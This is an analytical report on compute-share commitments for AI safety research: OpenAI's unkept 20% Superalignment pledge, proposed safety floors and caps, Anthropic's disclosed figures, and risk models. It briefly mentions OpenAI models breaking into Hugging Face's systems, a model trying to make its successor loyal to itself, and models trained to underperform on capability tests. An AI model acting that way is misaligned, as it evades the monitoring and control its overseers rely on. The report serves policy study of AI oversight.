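| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing | Compute secured to date |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | AI safety work across the company | Compute OpenAI had secured |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "Safety efforts across the entire company" | "The computing resources" |

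One critic accused OpenAI of denying what it had promised, because even people close to the company had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. The critic later published a correction, accepting that OpenAI had promised the compute to a problem that it expected many teams to work on. But the critic still thought OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team compute and never giving it a schedule.

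The correction was fair, but Kwon's reply also broadened the pledge. In 2023 OpenAI had treated the safety of its current products as separate from superintelligence alignment. Under Kwon's wording it could count both toward the 20%, which makes the target much easier to reach without giving any more compute to superintelligence alignment. The senators had made it easier for him to use the broader wording by asking about AI safety in general.

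### The figure of 1% to 2%

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The AI blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes much of what they found about the pledge. Four unnamed people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Some of these people may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two articles may not be independent evidence.

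The *New Yorker*'s sources were presumably describing a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time, while the promise was a share of what it had secured by July 2023, so comparing the two percentages doesn't establish that OpenAI delivered only a tenth or less of what it had promised. If capacity had doubled from 100 to 200 units in the meantime, 1% to 2% would be 2 to 4 units a year. That is far less than 20 units a year and somewhat less than 5, but it matches or exceeds the 1 or 2 units the team would have received at first if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the last year.

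There is no sign that OpenAI was following such a plan. According to the *New Yorker*, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If accurate, this is more damaging than the percentages, because a manager who expected the compute to arrive later could have said so. The passage Zvi quotes gives no source for this conversation, although Leike did speak to the magazine.

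The age of the chips matters too. Suppose a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does three times as much work as an old one. A team that gets two old chips has 2% of the chips but only 1% of the computing power. OpenAI could even argue that it had offered old machines, since it promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Tech Brew reported the 1% to 2% figure and the old hardware as a single finding, but the *New Yorker* attributes the hardware claim to just one researcher.

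OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved its better hardware for work that made money. An employee who posts as roon also wrote that the alignment team still exists and is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He said its work, such as looking for deceptive behaviour in models, addresses extreme risks as much as the original team's work did. Roon works on the team, so he is well informed but not neutral, and he gave no figures.

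Zvi objects that most of this work improves the safety of present and near-future systems and does little to solve superintelligence alignment. He may be right about the science, but he reads the pledge too strictly. In 2023 OpenAI said it would use current models to study many of these problems, including by automating the search for bad behaviour and deliberately training misaligned models to test its methods. Research of this kind should count towards the pledge, but routine training of ChatGPT on human feedback should not, because OpenAI had said that this technique would not be enough for superintelligence.

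### No public accounts

A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, might have forced the company to disclose the figures. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News.

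Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different OpenAI safety team, testified about the closure of her team and Superalignment. The Piedmont Exedra report of her testimony does not mention the 20% pledge. Under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial AI products needed large amounts of compute, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The report says she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, but Kahn's article, published in May of that year, is a more reliable source for the date.

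The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't show whether the company kept its compute pledge.

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announces that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The evaluations, as described, do not include checking how OpenAI divides its compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar figure, but it measures the extra compute used to monitor OpenAI's systems, not progress on the pledge.

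To show it had kept the pledge, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and which projects it counted. It could do this without revealing much about its current capacity, because the 20% is a share of what it had secured more than three years ago.

### Which failure it was

The evidence that OpenAI failed to deliver the compute to the Superalignment team is strong. It comes mostly from unnamed sources, but they agree with one another and with what Leike said publicly. OpenAI's best defence is that it never promised the whole 20% to one team. But it had called the team its "chief basic research bet", which is hard to reconcile with repeatedly refusing the team's requests for compute. No one has shown that other teams received the rest of the promised compute to work on the same problem.

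OpenAI still has until July 2027 to keep the pledge as written, and doing so may now cost it relatively little. The *New Yorker* estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion. If it was worth about that much, OpenAI could deliver all of it in one year for 2% of its expected computing costs in 2026. If roon is right about the current alignment team, OpenAI may already have delivered it. The company could then claim in 2027 that it had kept its word, even though in 2024 it closed the team it had announced alongside the pledge.

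After the team was disbanded, OpenAI also changed what counted toward the 20%. This made the pledge nominally easier to keep, but it can't explain why the researchers had been short of compute the year before.

There is little evidence that the pledge distorted OpenAI's work. None of these accounts includes a claim that the company funded weak projects to reach 20%, or moved researchers from useful work to work that was easier to count.

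Leike told the *New Yorker* that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, OpenAI got much of the benefit as soon as it made the promise, because researchers who might have left had a reason to stay. The sacrifice came later, each time managers had to give the team chips they could have used for something else. Ministers who announce generous aid and then cut it face the same temptation to promise now and withhold later, and OpenAI had set no penalty for breaking its pledge.

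OpenAI could easily have added a quarterly minimum, since it already set its compute budgets every quarter. Even at 5% a year, the team would have been due 1.25 of the original 100 units each quarter and could have seen by October 2023 whether the company was keeping its promise.

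## Proposals to spend a fixed share of AI research on safety

Three months after OpenAI announced its pledge, 25 researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI's target, this one would grow with the industry. In November 2026, a writer on an internet forum suggested devoting 25% of compute to safety once AI models reach a certain score on an index of capabilities.

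Neither proposal is based on an estimate of how much safety research would be enough. Both depend on a definition of safety research, which is harder to agree on than a definition of aid because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

### At least a third of research budgets

The call comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in its final form in May 2024. Its authors include several of the best-known computer scientists in AI and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They wrote that companies were tripling every year their investment in training the most advanced models, while only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

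Bengio and colleagues argued that making models bigger was unlikely to solve the safety problems by itself. They thought more research might make progress because few people had worked on many of these problems, but they admitted that nobody knew whether technical work could solve them in time. They also thought that preparing too early would do far less harm than preparing too late.

These are good arguments for spending much more on safety, but they support a fifth or a half about as well as a third. The main text contains no calculation of the fraction. It describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, but a company that put a third of its R&D into safety and the rest into capabilities would spend twice as much on capabilities. The two would match only if another third went to something else, such as product design. The authors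 may have picked a third because people remember it, which is an advantage by Schelling's argument.

A broad range of work counts toward the target. It includes research on making AI systems honest, reliable and understandable, as well as tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against people who misuse AI. It also includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect, which OpenAI had kept separate from its 20% pledge. A company could therefore meet the target by spending a third of its budget on this work, yet spend very little on preventing a loss of control over AI.

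Suppose a company has an R&D budget of 100 and spends 6 of it on safety. To raise safety's share to a third at once, it would have to cut everything else from 94 to 67. The target is much less painful for a growing company. If the budget doubles to 200, the company can spend a third on safety and still raise everything else from 94 to 133. But safety spending then has to grow elevenfold, from 6 to 67, and the company may not find enough people who can use the money well. British aid officials struggled when their budget rose by only a third.

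### 25% of compute at 205 points

The newer proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), is a short pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. It attracted little attention but is useful because it shows where its numbers come from. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on a single scale.

ptd bases its proposal to spend 25% of AI research on safety on a comparison with nuclear power. It estimates that safety accounts for at least 20% to 30% of the capital cost of a nuclear plant, and takes the midpoint of that range. The share would then rise as models became more capable.

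The 205-point figure depends on a comparison of two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. If danger doubles every 5 points, damage would reach $700 billion after about 34 more points starting from $6 billion, or about 39 starting from $3 billion. An AI attack as costly as Chernobyl would therefore become possible between 203 and 208 points.

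ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If danger doubles every 10 points instead, the range becomes 238 to 248. The post cites a forecast that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210, so on this slower assumption the commitment would start only after that had happened.

More fundamentally, the nuclear comparison treats a result of safety requirements as a target. Regulators require a nuclear plant to have particular safety equipment, and the share of the plant's cost that goes to safety depends on what that equipment costs. Engineers know roughly what a containment building does. An AI company told to spend 25% on safety would have the percentage without the engineering knowledge that made the spending useful in nuclear power. This is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

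ptd doesn't claim that 25% would be enough. The post says it looks like "a bad joke" beside plans that would hold capability research below 20% of compute, and defends it as a precedent that companies might actually accept. That is a reasonable case for a modest target, though it doesn't favour 25% over 15%. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also uses 25% as its example, but for a minimum that the law would enforce.

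### What Anthropic reported

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies report how they divide their compute. The paper included a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, in which safety work took about 6% of AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

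News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of R&D compute that went to research led by AI systems. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. A Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary), fits the Globes description better, since it says that 6% to 12% went to safety depending on the type of research. But Ghaffary calls the numerator "safety monitoring" and the denominator "computing resources", and both terms differ from those in the other two reports. Reports of OpenAI's pledge also left out its qualifications.

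The amount a fixed share provides depends heavily on whether it is a share of R&D compute or of total compute. Anthropic's financial accounts imply that serving paying customers made up at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). If R&D used 70% of Anthropic's compute, 6% of R&D compute would be about 4% of the total.

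Safety's share of compute in a single week may not be representative. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute in a normal week, including 50 for one large training run and 6 for safety. If it pauses the run and leaves those machines idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6% to 12%, although the safety researchers have no more compute than before. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, so a safety share measured then could have been unusually high.

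The 6% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, though the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures of this kind. Anthropic had no target to meet, which is some reason to trust the estimate. If governments or rivals start to judge companies by this number, Anthropic will have more reason to define safety research broadly.

No other large developer seems to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that most of the company's compute and investment went to "long-term, foundational research", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). He was disputing claims from current and former employees that OpenAI had moved resources away from such research, which covers far more than safety.

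Figures for staff are just as scarce. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, among other measures. They warn that existing data may not show whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. Time records would also show whether a company with a high safety compute share had many people working on safety or was only running a few large experiments.

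### Four hard cases

OpenAI introduced its new monitoring system after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Constantin, the system adds 20% only to the compute used by the work it monitors. If it monitored half of a company's 100 units of compute, it would add 10 units, or 9% of the new total. If it monitored everything, it would add 20 units, or 17%, so a company that counted monitoring toward a one-third target could get halfway there without doing any safety research.

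Monitoring may do more to prevent harm this year than any research project, so a target for safety spending in general should include it. But it is a running cost rather than research. It also grows with the amount of risky work, so the company that runs the largest number of dangerous experiments could report the most safety compute.

Training a model to follow instructions is harder to classify. A system that misunderstands what people want could do great harm while appearing to obey them. But customers also prefer a model that does what they ask, so a company will train it to do so without any spending target. A target would therefore produce almost no additional work of this kind, even if the work makes the model safer.

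Security has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be able to require protection against hackers working for foreign states, and a stolen model could cause serious harm. But they list this with their proposals for government, separately from their research problems. Security also protects a company's trade secrets, so the company would pay for much of it anyway. Good security needs skilled staff more than AI chips, so it would add little to a compute target even if it counted.

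The one-third proposal explicitly includes interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. If a team looking for signs of deception finds that part of a model does nothing useful, and another team uses that finding to train the next model more cheaply, the research has produced an unintended capability externality.

Under the strict rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), compute counts as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Compute for filters that check for misuse goes on a separate line. In an illustrative disclosure, Dean and Larsen give 64% of a company's compute to capabilities R&D and 4% to other R&D, so other R&D is about 6% of the two combined. That share matches Anthropic's estimate, but the two definitions may differ.

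The hypothetical company below uses 100 units of compute for R&D and protective work. Each row adds another kind of work to the company's definition of safety.

| What the company counts as safety | Units added | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research with no significant benefit to capabilities | 6 | 6% |
| Interpretability that also improves models | 4 | 10% |
| Monitoring and security | 6 | 16% |
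| Training models to follow instructions | 10 | 26% |

A company would already meet a 25% target under the broadest definition of safety work, but would have to quadruple that work under the narrowest. Auditors in China could catch a firm that recorded a manager's salary as research, but someone can honestly defend every definition in this table.

Dean and Larsen recognise that companies may misclassify work without meaning to deceive anyone. They propose that a company publish descriptions of a random sample of, for example, 30 projects it has classed as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a fifth of the compute in that class were mislabelled, the chance that the sample would include no mislabelled projects is only about 0.1%, but if a twentieth were mislabelled, it is about 21%. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its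 description, and a company can describe almost any project in a way that stresses safety.

Their rule suits their aim of slowing capability research. A rule that excludes all work with side benefits is less suitable for a minimum safety share, because some of the best safety research may have them. If none of that research counted, a company trying to reach 25% would have a reason to drop a useful project for a worse one with no commercial value. A third category for work that advances both safety and capabilities would help, much as NATO separates core defence spending from spending on bridges.

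### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied one part of this problem in *Safetywashing*. They asked whether the tests that companies use to show safety progress measure anything different from general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so the researchers could combine the results into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and one near zero means they are unrelated.

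Two of the tests measured how well a model's answers matched what people want, which many developers treated as a sign of alignment.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, which scores answers in a set of conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues regard anything below 40% as low. The two alignment tests therefore behaved much like ordinary capability tests, and a company could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model. The researchers also found high correlations for many other safety tests, and concluded that nobody could reliably predict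 which tests would have them.

That is strong evidence against using such scores to show that safety money is well spent, but weaker evidence about the research itself. Scores on a test can correlate with capability across 26 models even if a particular safety method raises them without making a model more capable. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a safety test good, since a useless test could have one too. The models they tested, such as Llama 3, are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

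In 2024, Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of new safety tests report each test's correlation with capability. They defined safety progress as work that improves safety disproportionately, while Dean and Larsen's 2026 rule excludes anything with a capability benefit. An interpretability method that greatly improves safety and slightly improves capability would count under the 2024 definition but fail the 2026 rule.

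### When safety work speeds up capabilities

Gan, an economist, has modelled what happens when a company must decide what share of its compute to spend on safety before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the baseline, the company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. In the model, safety knowledge reduces the chance of losing control of AI at every later stage.

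Gan tested a limited set of fixed rules and found that committing to a share in advance did little harm unless safety work also advanced capabilities. If it does, each new level of capability can arrive sooner, when the company has had less time to learn how to control it. A fixed safety share is therefore a much better idea if most safety research does little to advance capabilities, but nobody has measured how much it advances them.

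The model also suggests why a fivefold increase in the share would not make progress five times as fast. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If *s* is the new share and 5% the old one, the rate of learning is multiplied by:

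½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% raises the rate by about a fifth, and increasing it to 25% raises the rate by about 62%. Gan chose this formula for an illustrative scenario, so these figures show what diminishing returns could look like and are not a forecast.

A fixed share also doesn't specify what the company should cut to meet it. In the model, taking compute from customers leaves the pace of capability research unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays later models and gives safety researchers more time. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how much compute customers could use once capability research was finished. Gan calculates that capability research is cheaper to cut when it uses more than about 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures a higher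 safety share should come from capability research.

The two proposals differ on timing. ptd would start at 25% once models become dangerous and raise the share from there. Gan finds that when the compute for safety comes from customers, a company should usually spend more on safety early, relative to what it gives customers, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risks. In the baseline, doing this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so the argument about timing is more reliable than the size of the reduction.

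### What a compute target would favour

A compute target favors safety projects that use a lot of compute. Suppose a company must raise its safety compute from 6 units to 25. A team of three theorists uses 0.1 units, and a team of three experimenters who train hundreds of small models to study deception uses 5. The company could close the gap by adding four teams of experimenters or 190 teams of theorists. Even a manager who thought the theorists were doing better work would have a strong reason to hire experimenters.

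The target would also discourage efficiency. If the experimenters found a way to get the same results with a tenth of the compute, the company's safety share would fall by 4.5 percentage points, and the company would have to find something else to run to meet the target. American insurers faced a similar incentive when a rule that they spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care removed their reason to bargain for lower bills.

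Bengio and colleagues avoid part of this problem by proposing a share of budgets, which include salaries. They also say that simply using more compute to train bigger models can advance capabilities but can't solve the research problems they describe. However, a company that spends 80% of its R&D budget on compute and 20% on staff can't spend a third of that budget on safety through salaries alone, even if every researcher it employs works on safety.

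Companies already neglect some kinds of safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) listed nine papers from companies on safety evaluations, three on honest AI, two on designing systems to be safe from the start, and none on the risks of several AI systems interacting. A compute target would give managers no particular reason to fill these gaps.

A fixed share might still help researchers who need large experiments. Leike's team at OpenAI complained of too little compute. Researchers there have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and people close to the company told The Irish Times that those working outside large language models often got none, or too little to test their ideas. A guaranteed share could protect safety projects from the same shortage.

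AI agents may also weaken the distinction between compute and staff. Anthropic has about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering work at any moment, according to Globes. If agents can do useful theoretical work, a company can spend compute on theory by running more of them, so a compute target becomes less biased towards big experiments. The company would still need people to judge whether the agents' work was good.

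These arguments are based on incentives. Neither Gan nor Ren and colleagues measured whether a target changes what safety researchers work on, and there has been little to measure because no large developer is known to have worked under a binding safety share. Researchers also have no AI data comparable to the Chinese tax returns. They would need records of each safety project's subject, compute and staff time from before a company adopted a target, but Anthropic's public estimate covers only one week.

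## Compute floors enforced by a regulator

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the US government require companies building the most advanced AI models to use at least 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research.

The group's main aim is to slow AI development, and the two floors together leave only 5% of compute for research that makes models more capable. In the example disclosure that Dean and Larsen published in November, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers. To comply, it would have to cut capability research by more than 90%. The cut would shrink as the company's total compute grew, because the floors are shares of that total. If the company started with 100 units of compute and doubled them every six months, 5%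 of its compute would equal the original 64 units after about 22 months.

The group is confident that strong limits make sense once AI systems can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' central estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The group suggests four policies, including the floors. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve customers. Another would bar companies from using any model in AI research until nine months after its training ended.

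Companies could also cheat on the customer floor. A developer might sell computing time to a friendly firm, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data back. Capability research would then appear in the accounts as customer service. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would place auditors inside each company to check.

### Checking publication instead of purpose

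Auditors would find it much harder to check the 25%, because so much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by having them check only that the company had published the code and results of everything it ran on that compute, so they wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety work. A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety charities.

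Suppose a capability experiment uses $10 million of compute and gives a company an advantage worth $15 million if the results stay secret. If the company has to publish the results to count the experiment as safety research, its rivals benefit too, and the advantage might shrink to $3 million, less than the compute cost. The company therefore has little reason to pass off its best capability work as safety.

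Publication removes most of the reward for relabelling, but not all of it. The company has to spend 25% of its compute on published work whatever it studies, so it spends the $10 million either way. A published capability result worth $3 million to the company is still more attractive than a safety result worth $1 million. The rule also sets no standard of quality, so a company could comply by publishing enormous experiments from which nobody learns anything.

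Publication also has drawbacks. Companies would probably keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, so researchers might study systems unlike the ones that matter. The group would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. But auditors would have to make sure that any capability progress was published, so they would still have to tell safety from capability in the cases where the company most wanted secrecy.

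The group suggests starting with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough that companies would do little harm if they spent it all on capabilities. The regulator would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor towards 25%. This precaution is sensible, but it requires someone to measure both kinds of progress.

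When the group modelled the full floors, it assumed that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly, which would raise capability research's effective share from 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured this side effect. If half of the safety compute advanced capabilities, the effective share would be 17.5%.

The group also describes an alternative that it considers about as good. Companies could keep their safety research private. Auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability findings in its own models, and the regulator would adjust the floor accordingly. Researchers could then work on the company's real systems, but the scheme depends on the judgement that publication was meant to make unnecessary.

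### From a floor to a cap

Dean and Larsen's November proposal, published on the group's blog, returns to classifying research. Each company would log every job it runs, convert the compute used on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

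Dean and Larsen then propose limiting capability research directly, with no separate minimum for safety. In one illustration, a company cuts capability research to 19% of its compute, which raises the share for customers to 51% and the share for other research to 11%, less than half of the safety floor proposed in August.

A cap on capability research is less likely than a floor to cause waste, because a company with no good safety projects can sell the compute to customers. But a cap doesn't guarantee any safety research, and it restores the full incentive to relabel, because a company that disguises capability research as safety research can exceed the cap and keep the results secret.

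Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a period of extremely fast progress once AI systems do most AI research themselves. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any detail.

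### Where the extra time falls

The AI Futures Project criticises its own floors, arguing that the pace of AI progress is an imperfect proxy for risk. It also argues that a constant share provides most of its extra time at low capability levels, when the group thinks time is least valuable.

Gan's equations show how large this effect could be. In Gan's baseline, capability research starts with half of a company's compute and takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all the programming to AI that outperforms top experts. More capable models speed up research, so the second half of this progress takes much less time than the first. The table gives the results of the same equations for a company whose capability research effectively gets 10% of compute, as the AI Futures Project assumed for its floors.

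| | Capability research gets 50% | Capability research gets 10% | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the capability gain | 15.1 months | 24.5 months | 9.4 months |
| Second half | 2.9 months | 3.7 months | 0.8 months |
| Whole period | 18 months | 28.2 months | 10.2 months |

More than 90% of the delay comes in the first half, but in Gan's baseline three quarters of the danger comes in the second. The delay would also use up most of America's lead, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

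A regulator could reduce the problem by tightening the shares as models improve. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the floors, though companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues similarly that pauses do not maximise the time available at the most critical capability levels. It recommends layered limits on research compute that change over time, plus a tax on the use of AI above a certain capability.

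### A limit on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would most like a government to limit risk directly, if it can do so well. Several outside organisations with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to disaster over a coming period. The government would average the estimates for each company and require that average to stay below a maximum.

A company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself should withdraw that model, whatever share of compute the company spends on safety. Withdrawing it earns no credit under a compute floor, but would lower the company's assessed risk under a risk limit. A risk limit would also give the company a reason to choose safer designs that cost more to run, and would let it move faster when it had good evidence that doing so was safe.

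To illustrate the limit, the group supposes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that risk limits could cut this to about 40%. With three leading companies, it calculates a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each. The group calls this enormously high, noting that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

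The monthly figure also depends on how long development takes. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk of disaster every month, the chance of at least one is about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. A regulator that slowed development by a year and kept the limit at 1% would miss its own target of 40%.

Assessors would get little feedback on whether they were right. If one assessor puts a company's risk of disaster at 0.5% a month and another at 2%, the first expects a 94% chance of a year without disaster and the second 78%. A year without disaster would do little to show which assessor was right. The research organisation METR already assesses risks at several AI companies, but its published risk report gives no numerical estimates of the kind this policy needs.

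Such uncertain estimates are easy to manipulate. The group expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe, and warns that a badly run scheme could displace rules that are harder to game. Officials could also use the assessments to punish a company they disliked, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. A compute share applies equally to every company, and an official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch. A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to fund research whose benefits come years later.

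The group's sequence of policies makes sense given these problems, because a government can count chips before it can judge risk competently. Auditors who spend a few years counting chips would also learn how the companies work.

### Who should give up the compute

A higher safety share has to take compute from somewhere, and Gan compares the two main sources, customers and capability research. The model gives the chance of losing control of AI in any month as:

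(*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger of having models at the current level of capability, *v* is the speed of progress, *k* is the danger of each step forward and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves the danger in every later month.

Taking compute from capability research delays each new level of capability. The company then spends more months exposed to *h*, but also has more time to build up *S*. In the baseline, the extra time to build up *S* has the stronger effect, so taking a unit of compute from capability research cuts risk by 25% more than taking one from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from customers would cut risk more.

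Slowing research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that the company frees up when it finishes its capability research. The wait for compute matters only if customers could use it. Gan quantifies the risk removed for each unit of service that customers lose.

| Share of compute customers can use after capability research ends | Customers give up compute | Capability research gives up compute |
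|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers costs less in the first row, while taking it from capability research costs less in the second. The costs are equal when customers can use 63.5% of compute after the research ends.

The AI Futures Project's 70% floor for customers would force companies to take almost all the compute from capability research. This sacrifices less than taking it from customers if research already uses most of a company's compute, as Anthropic's accounts suggest, or if the regulator is willing to impose large losses on customers. Gan's main results cap those losses at 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the 18 months. With a cap above about 30%, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less even if customers could use all the compute this releases.

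These answers depend on how quickly the value of extra AI services falls as more are provided. Gan assumes that total value rises with the square root of the quantity and quality of service. If it levels off much faster, capability research should give up compute in every case, and if it levels off more slowly, customers should. Gan describes this assumption as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

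### From 75% to 51%

The headline results compare policies that impose the same 11.5% loss on customers.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Safety stays at 5% of compute | 75% |
| Safety gets a constant 14.8%, taken from customers | 57.7% |
| Safety starts above a third and falls to 5%, taken from customers | 51.0% |

Allowing the third policy to cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. The third policy reduces a 25% chance of catastrophe to about 14%, and a 5% chance to 2.6%. Someone who thinks the danger is small would therefore be imposing the same loss on customers for a much smaller benefit.

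Gan tests the harm from fixing a constant share in advance under 13 possibilities for how safety research works, including weak research and knowledge that applies poorly to stronger models. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the fixed share does at most 0.15 percentage points worse than the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, the loss reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed compute.

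But this test compares constant shares only with one another. The table shows that a constant share leaves the risk almost seven points higher than a share that starts high and falls, even when the regulator knows exactly how well the research works. So a constant share is a reasonable choice for a regulator who doesn't know how well safety research works, but it is still an inefficient use of the compute.

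Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down. When Gan's best policies cut capability research, they cut it mostly at the start, because an early delay gives researchers more time before every later danger. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late. They differ largely because Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety work at a given share of compute adds the same knowledge at every level of capability, while the AI Futures Project expects that month to add far more when much more capable AI systems can help with the research. No data can yet show which assumption is right.

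Gan's risk figures all rest on assumptions rather than observations. The starting 75% and the productivity of safety research both come from the AI Futures Project's illustration. Gan set the productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%. Because the model assumes that safety research works, it can't be evidence for that. It also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If the danger continues after that, a constant share set under the same limit on customer losses can leave the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

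### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and at what point, rather than require a particular compute share now. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute from the risky research to either spreading existing AI more widely or making further research safer. The AI Futures Project's two floors would direct compute to much the same uses.

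This approach could appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own development can accept a rule they expect never to apply. The threshold would be hard to notice in time, since a company could cross it internally months before releasing a model. The institute's report therefore concentrates on preparation, such as disclosure by companies, tools for verifying what their chips are doing, and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre.

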